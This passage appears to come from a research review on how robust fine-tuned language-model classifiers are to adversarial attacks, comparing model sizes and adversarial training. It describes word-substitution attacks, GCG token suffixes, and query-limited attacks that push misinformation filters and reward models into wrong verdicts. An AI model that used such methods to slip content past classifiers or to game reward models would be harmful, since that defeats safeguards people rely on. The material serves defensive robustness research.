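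More training before the final task does not always improve robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on 12,000 texts labelled for one kind of bias and then on 600 texts labelled for another. The extra stage raised the attack success rate against RoBERTa-base in every combination they tried, compared with training on the 600 texts alone. On political bias, the average rate under TextFooler and A2T rose from 34.8% to 44.5%, while clean accuracy barely changed. We would expect this if each round of fine-tuning distorts pretrained features, but Turbal and colleagues did not measure those features.

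Raman and colleagues tested only networks with fewer than a billion parameters, partly because each attack took about a day on one graphics processor. They compared pretrained with random parameters only on RoBERTa-base, so the comparison cannot show whether pretraining adds more robustness in a larger network.

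## Fine-tuned classifiers from one million to seven billion parameters

Przybyła and colleagues used BODEGA, their benchmark for misinformation classifiers, to run the same eight attacks on an LSTM with about one million parameters, on BERT, and on the two- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a language model Google released in 2024. They conclude that classifiers built on newer, larger models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors. Their detailed results don't support "usually", because most of their word-substitution attacks scored lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT.

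### Four tasks and four classifiers

In every BODEGA task, the classifier labels a text as credible or not. For hyperpartisan news, it predicts from a whole article whether journalists consider the source strongly biased. For propaganda, it detects whether a single sentence uses any of 14 persuasion techniques, such as flag-waving. For fact-checking, it predicts whether the supplied Wikipedia evidence supports or refutes a claim.

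In the rumour task, the input is a Twitter thread. The test threads are all about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, while the training threads are about other events, so the task also tests how well a classifier handles an unfamiliar subject.

The table gives each classifier's F-score, which is high only if the classifier catches most of the non-credible texts and raises few false alarms. The text lengths come from a later paper on the same data, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*.

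| Task | Average words | Training texts | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 60,235 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Propaganda | 24 | 12,675 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 172,763 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rumours | 320 | 8,694 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Przybyła and colleagues trained their bidirectional LSTM from scratch, whereas most of the LSTMs in earlier experiments started with pretrained GloVe vectors. They used BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, but list it at 340 million, the size of BERT-large.

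### How BODEGA scores an attack

Most studies set a floor on similarity and count how often the attack succeeds above it. Przybyła and colleagues set no floor, because they saw no clear way to choose one for such different tasks. They give each attacked text the score

changed × semantic similarity × character similarity

The first factor is 1 if the classifier's answer changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from BLEURT, a network trained to rate how well one sentence matches another. Character similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of characters to add, remove or replace and n is the length of the longer text. The attack's overall score is the average over all texts, and a higher score means a more vulnerable classifier.

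In one example, BERT-Attack tried 26 versions of a sentence about the Trump administration before it fooled the LSTM. Replacing the opening word "Despite" with "Given" lowered the LSTM's probability that the sentence was propaganda from 95% to 45%. The swap takes six character edits in a 131-character sentence, so the character similarity is 0.95. With a hypothetical BLEURT semantic similarity of 0.75, the score would be 0.72.

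Very different attacks can get the same score. An attack that succeeds on 60% of texts with an average similarity of 0.75 and one that succeeds on 90% with an average similarity of 0.5 both score 0.45.

Przybyła and colleagues ran every attack in two settings. The untargeted setting covers about 400 texts per task and counts any change of answer, even from wrong to right. The targeted setting covers only non-credible texts that the classifier had recognised as such, and the attacker has to make them pass as credible, like someone trying to get propaganda past a filter. The share of changed answers is then the attack success rate on those texts. The targeted samples are smaller. In the propaganda task, only about 120 sentences are non-credible, and each classifier missed some of them.

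Five of the eight attacks only replace words: BERT-Attack, TextFooler, PWWS, the genetic attack and PSO. BAE also inserts words, DeepWordBug misspells them, and SCPN paraphrases the text. None of the eight had a limit on queries.

### BERT against Gemma

The next table gives the score of the most successful attack on each classifier.

| Task | Setting | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
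| Hyperpartisan news | Targeted | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | Targeted | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | Targeted | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | Targeted | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Hyperpartisan news | Untargeted | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda | Untargeted | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact-checking | Untargeted | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
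| Rumours | Untargeted | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The LSTM was the most vulnerable in all eight rows. Among the pretrained models, BERT resisted attacks best in three of the four targeted tests. Its lead was largest in fact-checking, where the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. Przybyła and colleagues base their conclusion about size on these targeted results.

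In the untargeted setting, Gemma 7B was less vulnerable than BERT on hyperpartisan news and propaganda, about as vulnerable on rumours, and more vulnerable only in fact-checking. Across the five word-substitution attacks and four tasks, it had a lower score than BERT in 16 of 20 untargeted comparisons. In the targeted setting, it had the lower score in 11 of 20, with one tie, though some of these gaps are only 0.01.

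Success rates make it easier to see where the targeted results come from. The figures are percentages of the recognised non-credible texts.

| Task | Attack | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-Attack | 96 | 95 | 95 | 55 |
| Hyperpartisan news | TextFooler | 91 | 85 | 89 | 40 |
| Propaganda | BERT-Attack | 94 | 79 | 85 | 78 |
| Propaganda | TextFooler | 94 | 77 | 66 | 65 |
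| Fact-checking | BERT-Attack | 85 | 62 | 76 | 80 |
| Fact-checking | TextFooler | 75 | 49 | 38 | 40 |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 95 | 69 | 93 | 100 |
| Rumours | TextFooler | 96 | 70 | 86 | 90 |

In fact-checking, BERT resisted BERT-Attack better than either Gemma model did, but TextFooler fooled BERT more often than it fooled either Gemma model. The genetic attack, PWWS and PSO also scored lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT in this test. BERT's often-cited lead in fact-checking therefore depends on BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspected that such words disturb a BERT classifier less than other words do, which would produce this pattern.

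That can't be the whole explanation, because both Gemma models also did much worse than BERT on rumours under TextFooler. DeepWordBug's misspellings produced the highest rumour scores against the LSTM and BERT. Among the five word-substitution attacks, the highest scores on rumours were 0.44 against the LSTM, 0.35 against BERT, 0.41 against Gemma 2B and 0.44 against Gemma 7B, so the largest model was as vulnerable as the smallest.

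Targeted results also depend on which label a classifier tends to predict. BERT-Attack changed Gemma 7B's answer on 75% of all the news articles but on only 55% of the hyperpartisan ones that the model had classified correctly. If half of the 400 articles are hyperpartisan, the attack would have changed the answer on roughly nine in ten of the rest. Gemma 7B was thus harder to push from "hyperpartisan" to "credible" than the other way.

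On rumours it leaned the other way. BERT-Attack changed the classifier's answer on 52% of all threads and on every rumour the classifier had recognised. A developer could shift both results by changing the probability at which the classifier raises an alarm, without making the network more robust. The untargeted setting is therefore the better guide to general robustness, while the targeted one shows what a filter configured this way would let through.

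Model size, or something correlated with it, helped much more against misspellings. In the targeted setting, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, had a success rate of 64% against BERT and 29% against Gemma 7B on propaganda detection. On fact-checking, the rates were 27% and 3%.

### Other differences between BERT and Gemma

BERT is an encoder that learned to fill in hidden words. Gemma is a generator that learned to predict the next word, from far more text. Przybyła and colleagues also fine-tuned the two in different ways. They updated all of BERT's parameters, but for Gemma they saved memory with QLoRA, a version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

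W′ = W + BA

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, so for a 3,000 × 3,000 matrix with r = 8, training adjusts 48,000 numbers instead of nine million. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in four-bit precision. Freezing most of the network might preserve pretrained features that help against attacks, or it might leave the network poorly adapted to the task.

The two Gemma models share a design and a fine-tuning method, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Gemma 7B's best score was lower in five of the eight rows above, by up to 0.26, and higher in the other three, by at most 0.03. This favours the larger model, although the biggest gap comes from the hyperpartisan test in which Gemma 7B leaned towards one answer.

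Changing the attacker's query limit can reverse the comparison with BERT. In their later paper, Przybyła and colleagues attacked the same four classifiers with at most 50 queries per text, which they consider closer to the daily posting limits of social media sites. They introduced an attack called TREPAT, which uses a language model to rewrite passages, splits the rewrites into small changes and tests combinations of them. These changes can span several words, so TREPAT is not limited to word substitution.

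With this budget, the best attack in fact-checking scored 0.38 against BERT and 0.30 against each Gemma model. BERT was also more vulnerable than the Gemma models on hyperpartisan news, but less vulnerable on propaganda and rumours. BERT-Attack alone scored between 0.23 and 0.24 against all three pretrained models in fact-checking, so the gap between them with unlimited queries nearly disappeared.

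On hyperpartisan news, BERT-Attack failed on every article, even against the LSTM. It tests the importance of each word before replacing any, and the articles average 709 words, so it ran out of queries before making its first replacement.

Classifiers also differ in how many words an attack must change. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports that most successful attacks on an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa changed a single word. Successes with one to three changes were most common against the LSTM and least common against RoBERTa, and the order reversed for successes with four or more. However, BERT and RoBERTa are close in size, and the study's RoBERTa was also adversarially trained, so this ordering is weak evidence about the effect of size.

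### T5, OPT and Llama under a gradient-based attack

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared more sizes within each family, fine-tuning five sizes of Google's T5, six of Meta's OPT and two of Meta's Llama. T5 has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer, while OPT and Llama have only a decoder. All three classify by generating a label such as "positive" after a prompt.

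The attack has full access to the network. It computes the gradient v of the loss with respect to the text's word vectors and uses it to find an influential word. It then collects possible replacements with DeepFool, a method that estimates the shortest way to change a classifier's answer, and discards those that are not similar enough to the original word. If e and e′ are the text's vectors before and after a replacement, the attack chooses the replacement with the largest value of

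|(e′ − e) · v| / ‖v‖

and repeats the procedure on the new text. This resembles the fast gradient attack that Wang, Yang and colleagues used for training small networks. Taken literally, though, the absolute value also rewards replacements that lower the loss, which could weaken the attack.

The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
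| T5, 60 million | 84.9 | 73.0 | 95.9 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| T5, 220 million | 94.6 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 41.0 | 58.2 |
| T5, 770 million | 83.1 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| T5, 3 billion | 64.4 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| T5, 11 billion | 47.5 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| OPT, 125 million | 23.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| OPT, 350 million | 19.2 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 18.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
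| OPT, 2.7 billion | 16.8 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 16.4 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 13.5 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 13.0 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

(Two of the figures for the largest T5 are uncertain. Yang and colleagues print 66.0% for IMDB in one table and 47.5% in another, and the first appears to be a copy of the row for a different model. On AG News, the accuracies they report before and after the attack imply a success rate of 8.1%, not 15.3%.)

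Larger T5 models resisted the attack much better on IMDB, AG News and DBPedia, but the largest T5 was hardly more robust than the smallest on SST-2 and MRPC, which have shorter texts. OPT improved more steadily with size, but by less. Going from 125 million to 13 billion parameters lowered the attack's success rate by 8 to 10 points on four datasets and raised it by 2.7 points on SST-2. The two Llama models differed by at most 4 points, and the larger one was more robust on only two of the five datasets.

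Part of OPT's gain in accuracy under attack comes from higher clean accuracy. On IMDB, clean accuracy rose from 86.2% to 94.3% from the smallest OPT model to the largest, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.4% to 80.2%. If the largest model had kept the same share of its correct answers under attack as the smallest, it would have scored 72.6%. Better resistance therefore accounts for about 7.5 points of the 13.8-point gain under attack.

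The gap between model families is far larger than the effect of size. On IMDB, the attack fooled the three-billion-parameter T5 on 64% of the reviews it had classified correctly, and a decoder-only OPT model of similar size on 17%. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models are more robust, but the attack may just work badly on them. It changed 3 to 7% of the words in IMDB reviews when attacking OPT, compared with 7 to 14% when attacking T5.

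The same problem does not occur when TextFooler attacks GPT-2, which is also a decoder-only model. Raman and colleagues found GPT-2 less accurate than BERT under that attack. Yang and colleagues ran only one attack on the OPT and T5 models, and a second attack on them could show how much of the gap is real.

Their other tests help interpret BODEGA. They fine-tuned a T5 model and two OPT models on IMDB with and without LoRA, and the attack success rate changed by less than half a point each time. Storing the weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits changed it by at most 2 points. QLoRA is therefore unlikely to explain why Gemma did better or worse than BERT, although these tests used a different attack and models of at most 2.7 billion parameters.

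The output layer mattered more, at least in small models. When Yang and colleagues gave OPT a new classification layer instead of having it generate the label, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 23.0% to 31.5% for the smallest model but only from 15.0% to 16.4% for the largest. The benefit of size is therefore nearly twice as large with a classification layer. Raman and colleagues had also found that avoiding new layers made RoBERTa more robust. Yang and colleagues suggest that DeepFool finds the right direction more easily through a classification layer. If so, the new layer may help the attack rather than damage the network.

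They also tested Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google trained further on more than a thousand tasks with written instructions. This extra training made the classifier easier to attack at four of the five sizes, even though some of the tasks resembled IMDB. At the largest size, the attack succeeded 66.0% of the time against Flan-T5 and 47.5% of the time against plain T5.

### Ten models with 600 labelled texts

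Turbal and colleagues report a different benefit of size. They fine-tuned ten models on 600 labelled texts to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. They did this with and without the extra stage of training, on another kind of bias, that had made RoBERTa-base more vulnerable. The table shows the success rates of attacks on these models, averaged over the three tasks and two attacks, TextFooler and A2T.

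| Model | Parameters | Direct fine-tuning | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | 49.5 | 52.1 |
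| Gemma (LoRA) | 2 billion | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | 50.0 | 48.8 |

Turbal and colleagues describe the larger models as more resilient, meaning that the extra stage did them less harm. It raised the success rate by 6.4 points for BERT-base but 1.6 for BERT-large, and by 4.9 points for the smallest GPT-2 but 0.6 for GPT-2 large. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the rate fell slightly.

With direct fine-tuning, however, the three models above a billion parameters had the highest attack success rates in the table. TextFooler fooled Gemma on 82% of the political texts it had classified correctly, compared with 58% for BERT-base and 45% for RoBERTa-base. Within the families that Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned in full, size made little difference. By these figures, BERT's vulnerability rose by 2.7 points with size, although they write that it fell.

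LoRA makes both findings harder to interpret. The three largest models kept their pretrained parameters frozen, so the extra stage could not overwrite them. This could explain why that stage did Gemma and Phi-2 so little harm, but not the result for GPT-2 large, which had no frozen parameters. LoRA also starts from random numbers, and 600 texts may be too few to train it well. Yang and colleagues found that LoRA made no difference, but they used the whole IMDB training set.

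The amount of labelled data might also explain some of the disagreement with BODEGA. TextFooler fooled Gemma 2B less often than BERT in fact-checking, which had the most training texts, and much more often on rumours, which had the fewest. But Gemma 2B also did better than BERT on propaganda, which had only 12,675 training texts. The tasks differ in subject and text length too, and none of these studies varied the amount of data while holding the task fixed.

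### Reports of complete resistance

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports attack success rates of 0% for RoBERTa and Flan-T5, and 93.75% for BERT. These figures are poor evidence of robustness because the classifiers hardly worked before the attacks. BERT correctly labelled 48 of 100 film-review texts, about the same as guessing between two labels, and TextFooler then made it mislabel 45 of those 48.

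RoBERTa's result comes from running BERT-Attack on 20 texts. RoBERTa misclassified 13 of them before any attack, which left seven to attack. The attack failed on all seven, but that is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. The paper's summary table gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would leave only four texts to attack.

Gidatkar and colleagues do not describe any fine-tuning on the task. A RoBERTa with an untrained output layer may give nearly the same answer to every text, whatever words are substituted. They also write that they tested RoBERTa on question answering and BERT on sentiment, so the two success rates may not be for the same task. Larger experiments contradict both zeros. In tests by Raman and colleagues, TextFooler changed more than half of RoBERTa's correct answers to wrong ones, and the attack by Yang and colleagues fooled a Flan-T5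 of about the same size on 89% of IMDB reviews.

### Classifiers that people download

Researchers trained most of the classifiers in these experiments themselves. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* instead examines models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained networks. Of the 45,688 text classifiers on the site in January 2024, the 20 most popular accounted for 86% of downloads, so a weakness in one of them can affect many users.

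The study attacked 20 classifiers, including some of the most downloaded, with six methods, using 100 texts from each of four sentiment datasets. Average success rates ranged from 30% to 78% across classifiers, with a mean of 52.7%. TextFooler and PWWS, the two word-substitution attacks, succeeded most often.

The individual rates are hard to interpret because many of the classifiers were not built for English reviews. Some detect hate speech, suicidal posts or sentiment in Japanese. A suicide detector's answer on a film review may mean little even before an attack changes it. The study also does not compare classifiers by size, and 14 of the 18 models in its fine-tuning comparisons use BERT's architecture.

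Its results on shared weaknesses matter more for anyone who builds on a public model. When an attack on a text succeeded against the original classifier, attacking the same text succeeded 78.6% of the time against a version that another developer had fine-tuned further, compared with 58.2% for texts in general. An attacker could therefore use the public model to find promising texts before querying the private one.

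## Adversarial training across model sizes up to 12 billion parameters

None of the fine-tuned models above a billion parameters in those studies had adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained classifiers of up to 12 billion parameters and brought the attack success rate below 5% at every size. However, their attacks add a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text, usually at the end, rather than swapping words for synonyms, so the results are only indirect evidence about word-substitution attacks.

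### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of ten open models that share a design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, which makes them unusually good for isolating the effect of size. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's word-predicting layer with a classification layer, leaving between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 labelled examples. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but adversarially trained only those of up to 7 billion.

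The six tasks each have two possible answers. IMDB and Spam (detecting spam emails) are ordinary text classification. For Helpful and Harmless, the classifier picks the better of two chatbot conversations. For PasswordMatch, it decides whether two strings are the same, and for WordLength, which of two words is longer. The smallest Pythia model was already 98% accurate on Spam, but on Helpful neither the smallest nor the largest did much better than 61%.

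The main attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts with ten arbitrary tokens. In each iteration, it uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist 256 replacements for each token, tests 128 of the resulting strings, and keeps the most effective one. Howe and colleagues also used RandomToken, which repeatedly draws ten random tokens until the classifier's answer changes or the budget runs out, and BEAST, which builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time.

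These attacks largely avoid the problem of altered meaning. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a report on an early version of the experiments, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) point out that a spam email is still spam with ten odd tokens at the end. The added tokens cannot change the right answer in PasswordMatch and WordLength, and the researchers checked a sample of attacked texts from the other tasks by hand.

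### Size without adversarial training

With normal fine-tuning, larger Pythia models were more robust on average, but the effect depended on the task. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded on almost 100% of the reviews that the smallest model had classified correctly, but on less than 20% for the largest model. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Size made no difference on WordLength.

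Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models gained some robustness from pretraining on text generated by larger models. That robustness might be enough for an easy task like Spam.

Chance also has a large effect on robustness. In the early experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia models from several checkpoints in the last 3% of pretraining, which should be almost interchangeable. The resulting classifiers differed so much in robustness that the variation could exceed the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Comparing only two sizes, such as Gemma 2B with Gemma 7B or the two Llama models, can therefore easily mislead.

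He, Lin and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, that larger models were no more robust on IMDB. They ran GCG for ten iterations, as Howe and colleagues had done for that task. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against Pythia-1.4B, 99% against Qwen2.5-3B and 97% against Llama-3.1-8B.

The position of the added tokens may explain the conflict. Howe and colleagues put them just before a closing "Answer:", so the classifier makes its prediction from a token that the attacker can't change. He and colleagues describe adding them to the end of the input, where the classification layer would read an attacked token directly. Even random tokens fooled He and colleagues' three classifiers on 73 to 98% of the texts.

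### The training loop

Howe and colleagues' adversarial training works in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts with GCG, using the current version of the model.
2. Add the results, with their correct labels, to a pool of attacked texts from all rounds.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest from the original 20,000.

The first round mixes 200 attacked texts with 800 clean ones. From the fourth round on, each round uses 800 attacked texts and 200 clean ones. The pool of attacked texts then holds more than a round can use, so the procedure favours recent texts and those with a high loss. The attack also increases from 8 iterations to 64, because a weak attack would soon stop finding errors.

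This loop falls between two methods that other researchers tried on small networks. It reuses old attacks, as training on stored examples does, but it also keeps adding new attacks against the current model.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further training reduced it to below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or rose. The improvement also held against GCG with 128 iterations, twice as many as the strongest attack used in training.

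A small amount of adversarial training makes attacks much less effective. On Spam, attacks using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, attacks with the same budget succeeded less than 10% of the time.

### Fewer examples but more compute

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked texts, to reach a given level of robustness, partly because they were often more robust to begin with. Howe and colleagues found that large and small models improved at similar rates, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

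Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack initially succeeds 50% of the time against a large model and 90% against a small one, and that each round of adversarial training halves the odds of success. The odds start at 1 to 1 for the large model and 9 to 1 for the small one. Reducing the success rate below 5%, which means odds below 1 to 19, takes five rounds for the large model and eight for the small one.

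Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training, but the reduction is far too small to offset the extra compute each round takes. The compute needed to run or train a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, and finding attacks requires running the model many times. One round for the largest Pythia model therefore takes about 1,500 times as much compute as one for the smallest. Howe and colleagues gave the largest model 5 rounds and the smallest 60, so training the largest still took almost 130 times as much compute.

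Large models need fewer attacked texts for adversarial training, which is valuable when people have to write or check those texts. If a program generates them, a developer with a fixed compute budget gets more robustness from a small model, provided that its clean accuracy is good enough.

Training methods that use less compute can change this calculation. He and colleagues compared a version of the loop with two methods that never search for actual tokens. One shifts the word vectors, as FreeLB++ does in BERT, and the other shifts vectors in a middle layer of the network. The table gives GCG's success rate on IMDB in percent, followed by the compute per training step in trillions of operations.

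| Model | Normal fine-tuning | Training loop | Shifted word vectors | Shifted middle-layer vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 97 | 19 (162) | 19 (32) | 14 (29) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99 | 35 (331) | 35 (76) | 10 (66) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 58 (3,750) | 8 (185) | 2 (167) |

Embedding-space adversarial training therefore works in a model with eight billion parameters, with about a twentieth of the loop's computation per step. The loop did worst on the largest model, whereas Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer rounds. These results may not conflict, because the three models come from different families, and He and colleagues ran the loop for only four to seven rounds, with a lower learning rate for Llama.

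Training on shifted vectors worked badly on PasswordMatch, where the inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long. With Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 92% of the time after normal fine-tuning, 88% after training on shifted middle-layer vectors and 4% after the loop. FreeLB++ also did little to make BERT more robust on single sentences. When an attack changes a large part of a short text, training on real attacked texts may be worth the extra computation.

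He and colleagues also tried to reduce the compute needed for vector-shifting. They searched for harmful shifts in a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, and trained only a small correction to one layer of the full model. This cut the compute per step by about 30% on average, but GCG succeeded more often than it did after full training, with success rates of 15% against Llama and 33% against Pythia. Removing half of the neurons saved more compute but made the training almost useless, and GCG's success rate against Pythia rose to 89%.

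### Transfer to other attacks

A developer rarely knows which attack a classifier will face. Howe and colleagues therefore tested models trained against GCG on other attacks.

Training against GCG also made models of every size more robust to BEAST, roughly in proportion to their robustness against GCG. This was an easy test of transfer because BEAST is the weaker attack. Training on RandomToken, which is weaker than GCG, lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less.

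The later result reverses a finding from the early experiments, in which only the larger models gained much protection against GCG from training on RandomToken. Howe and colleagues had guessed that those models learned a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look strange. In the later paper, they suggest that such simple rules are enough to improve a small model, while a large one already resists simple attacks and needs harder examples. The later result covers a wider range of model sizes, since the early tests stopped at one billion parameters, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

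Model size helped most when Howe and colleagues changed where the attack added tokens, inserting them nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end. Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. The size needed for this transfer seems to depend on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters achieved it on Spam but not on the harder Harmless task.

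No model of any size reliably resisted the tokens when they came at the start of the text. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because it takes a lot of computation. These models process text from left to right, so an attack at the end can reuse the computation for everything before it, while a change at the start means processing the whole text again.

The failure matters for word substitutions because they can occur anywhere in a text. A classifier could resist appended tokens by learning to discount a suspicious ending, but that would not help if an attacker replaced "found" with "discovered" in the opening sentence. The classifier also can't ignore the synonyms, because they replace words it needs.

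### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's costs with the defender's. For Pythia models on Spam, they plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute that an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

A = c · Dˢ

where D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's and c is a constant. Doubling D multiplies the necessary A by 2ˢ. If s is 1, the attacker has to match every increase by the defender. The slope was below 1 at every size they studied, so the attacker could keep up while spending proportionally less.

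Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slope is 0.5 and an attacker needs 10 units of compute for a 2% success rate. If the defender quadruples the training compute, the attacker needs only 20 units to keep that rate. An attacker who also quadruples compute, to 40 units, has twice as much as necessary and will succeed more than 2% of the time.

A second relationship gives an idea of how much more. If κ is the attacker's compute and ρ the success rate, Howe and colleagues' results roughly follow

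ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ · κᵃ

with a and b depending on the model and task. Doubling κ multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. If a is 1, the attacker in the example would succeed almost 4% of the time.

The defender's prospects look better when model size also increases. Larger models' lines lie higher on the plot, which means attackers need more compute to reach the same success rate. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. But part of the extra compute is needed simply because each query to a larger model takes more computation. They also found that large models keep their initial lead without extending it, which gives little reason to expect adversarial training itself to become more effective as models grow.

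The slope describes how the two compute budgets grow, not which side uses more compute. A defender trains the model once, while the plotted attack compute is for a single text and is needed again for each new one. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training, which is the more realistic case.

### Word substitutions above one billion parameters

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a classifier with more than a billion parameters on synonym attacks and tested it against them. The largest model in Wang and Lin's benchmark, which covers several defences against TextFooler, has 567 million parameters. Wang and Lin left out Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B because of the cost and because both were less accurate than small encoders on unmodified texts in preliminary tests. But large models can be accurate classifiers. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B,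 it reached 97.1% accuracy on IMDB, higher than any BERT classifier in the experiments above.

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) combine adversarial training with LoRA and similar methods, a pairing they describe as little studied. They measure robustness to noise such as typing errors and swapped words, not to an attacker who searches for the most damaging synonyms.

The closest match is a study of reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B and attacked them by editing a bad response until it scored higher than a good one. One attack took replacements from a masked language model, as BAE does, without requiring them to be synonyms. Another used gradients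 to choose the new tokens, as HotFlip does.

The table gives success rates in percent, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. Each attack could take up to 512 steps, and failed attacks count as 512. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raised its score.

| Adversarial training | Masked-model swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Inserted sentence |
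|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 (49) | 95.3 (94) | 2.33 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 97.0 (76) | 68.3 (258) | 2.04 |
| Shifted word vectors | 98.0 (66) | 92.7 (123) | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 97.7 (74) | 92.0 (142) | 0.03 |
| Several methods combined | 97.0 (83) | 64.7 (272) | 0.03 |

Training on gradient-guided swaps helped most against the same kind of attack. Against swaps from the masked language model, none of the methods in the table lowered the success rate by more than 2.3 points, but the combined training raised the number of steps by 71%. Under the usual limits on how many words can be changed, attacks would succeed less often against a classifier that takes more edits to fool. Tamber and colleagues chose a high limit because lower ones can make models look more robust than they are.

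Their results also show that robustness does not transfer reliably between added and replaced text. Training on inserted sentences made the reward model somewhat harder to fool with swaps, but it made a smaller model that ranks search results easier to fool. The average number of gradient-guided steps needed to fool the smaller model fell from 62 to 52.

Howe and colleagues' success rates below 5% therefore poorly predict how often synonym attacks would succeed against large classifiers. Their finding that size alone does not reliably protect a classifier is more likely to hold for synonym attacks, since substitution attacks on Gemma, T5, OPT and Llama gave similarly mixed results. Adversarial training would probably help large classifiers resist synonym attacks too, but it would have to include substitutions throughout the text, and how much it would help at each size is unknown.

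## Large language models prompted to classify

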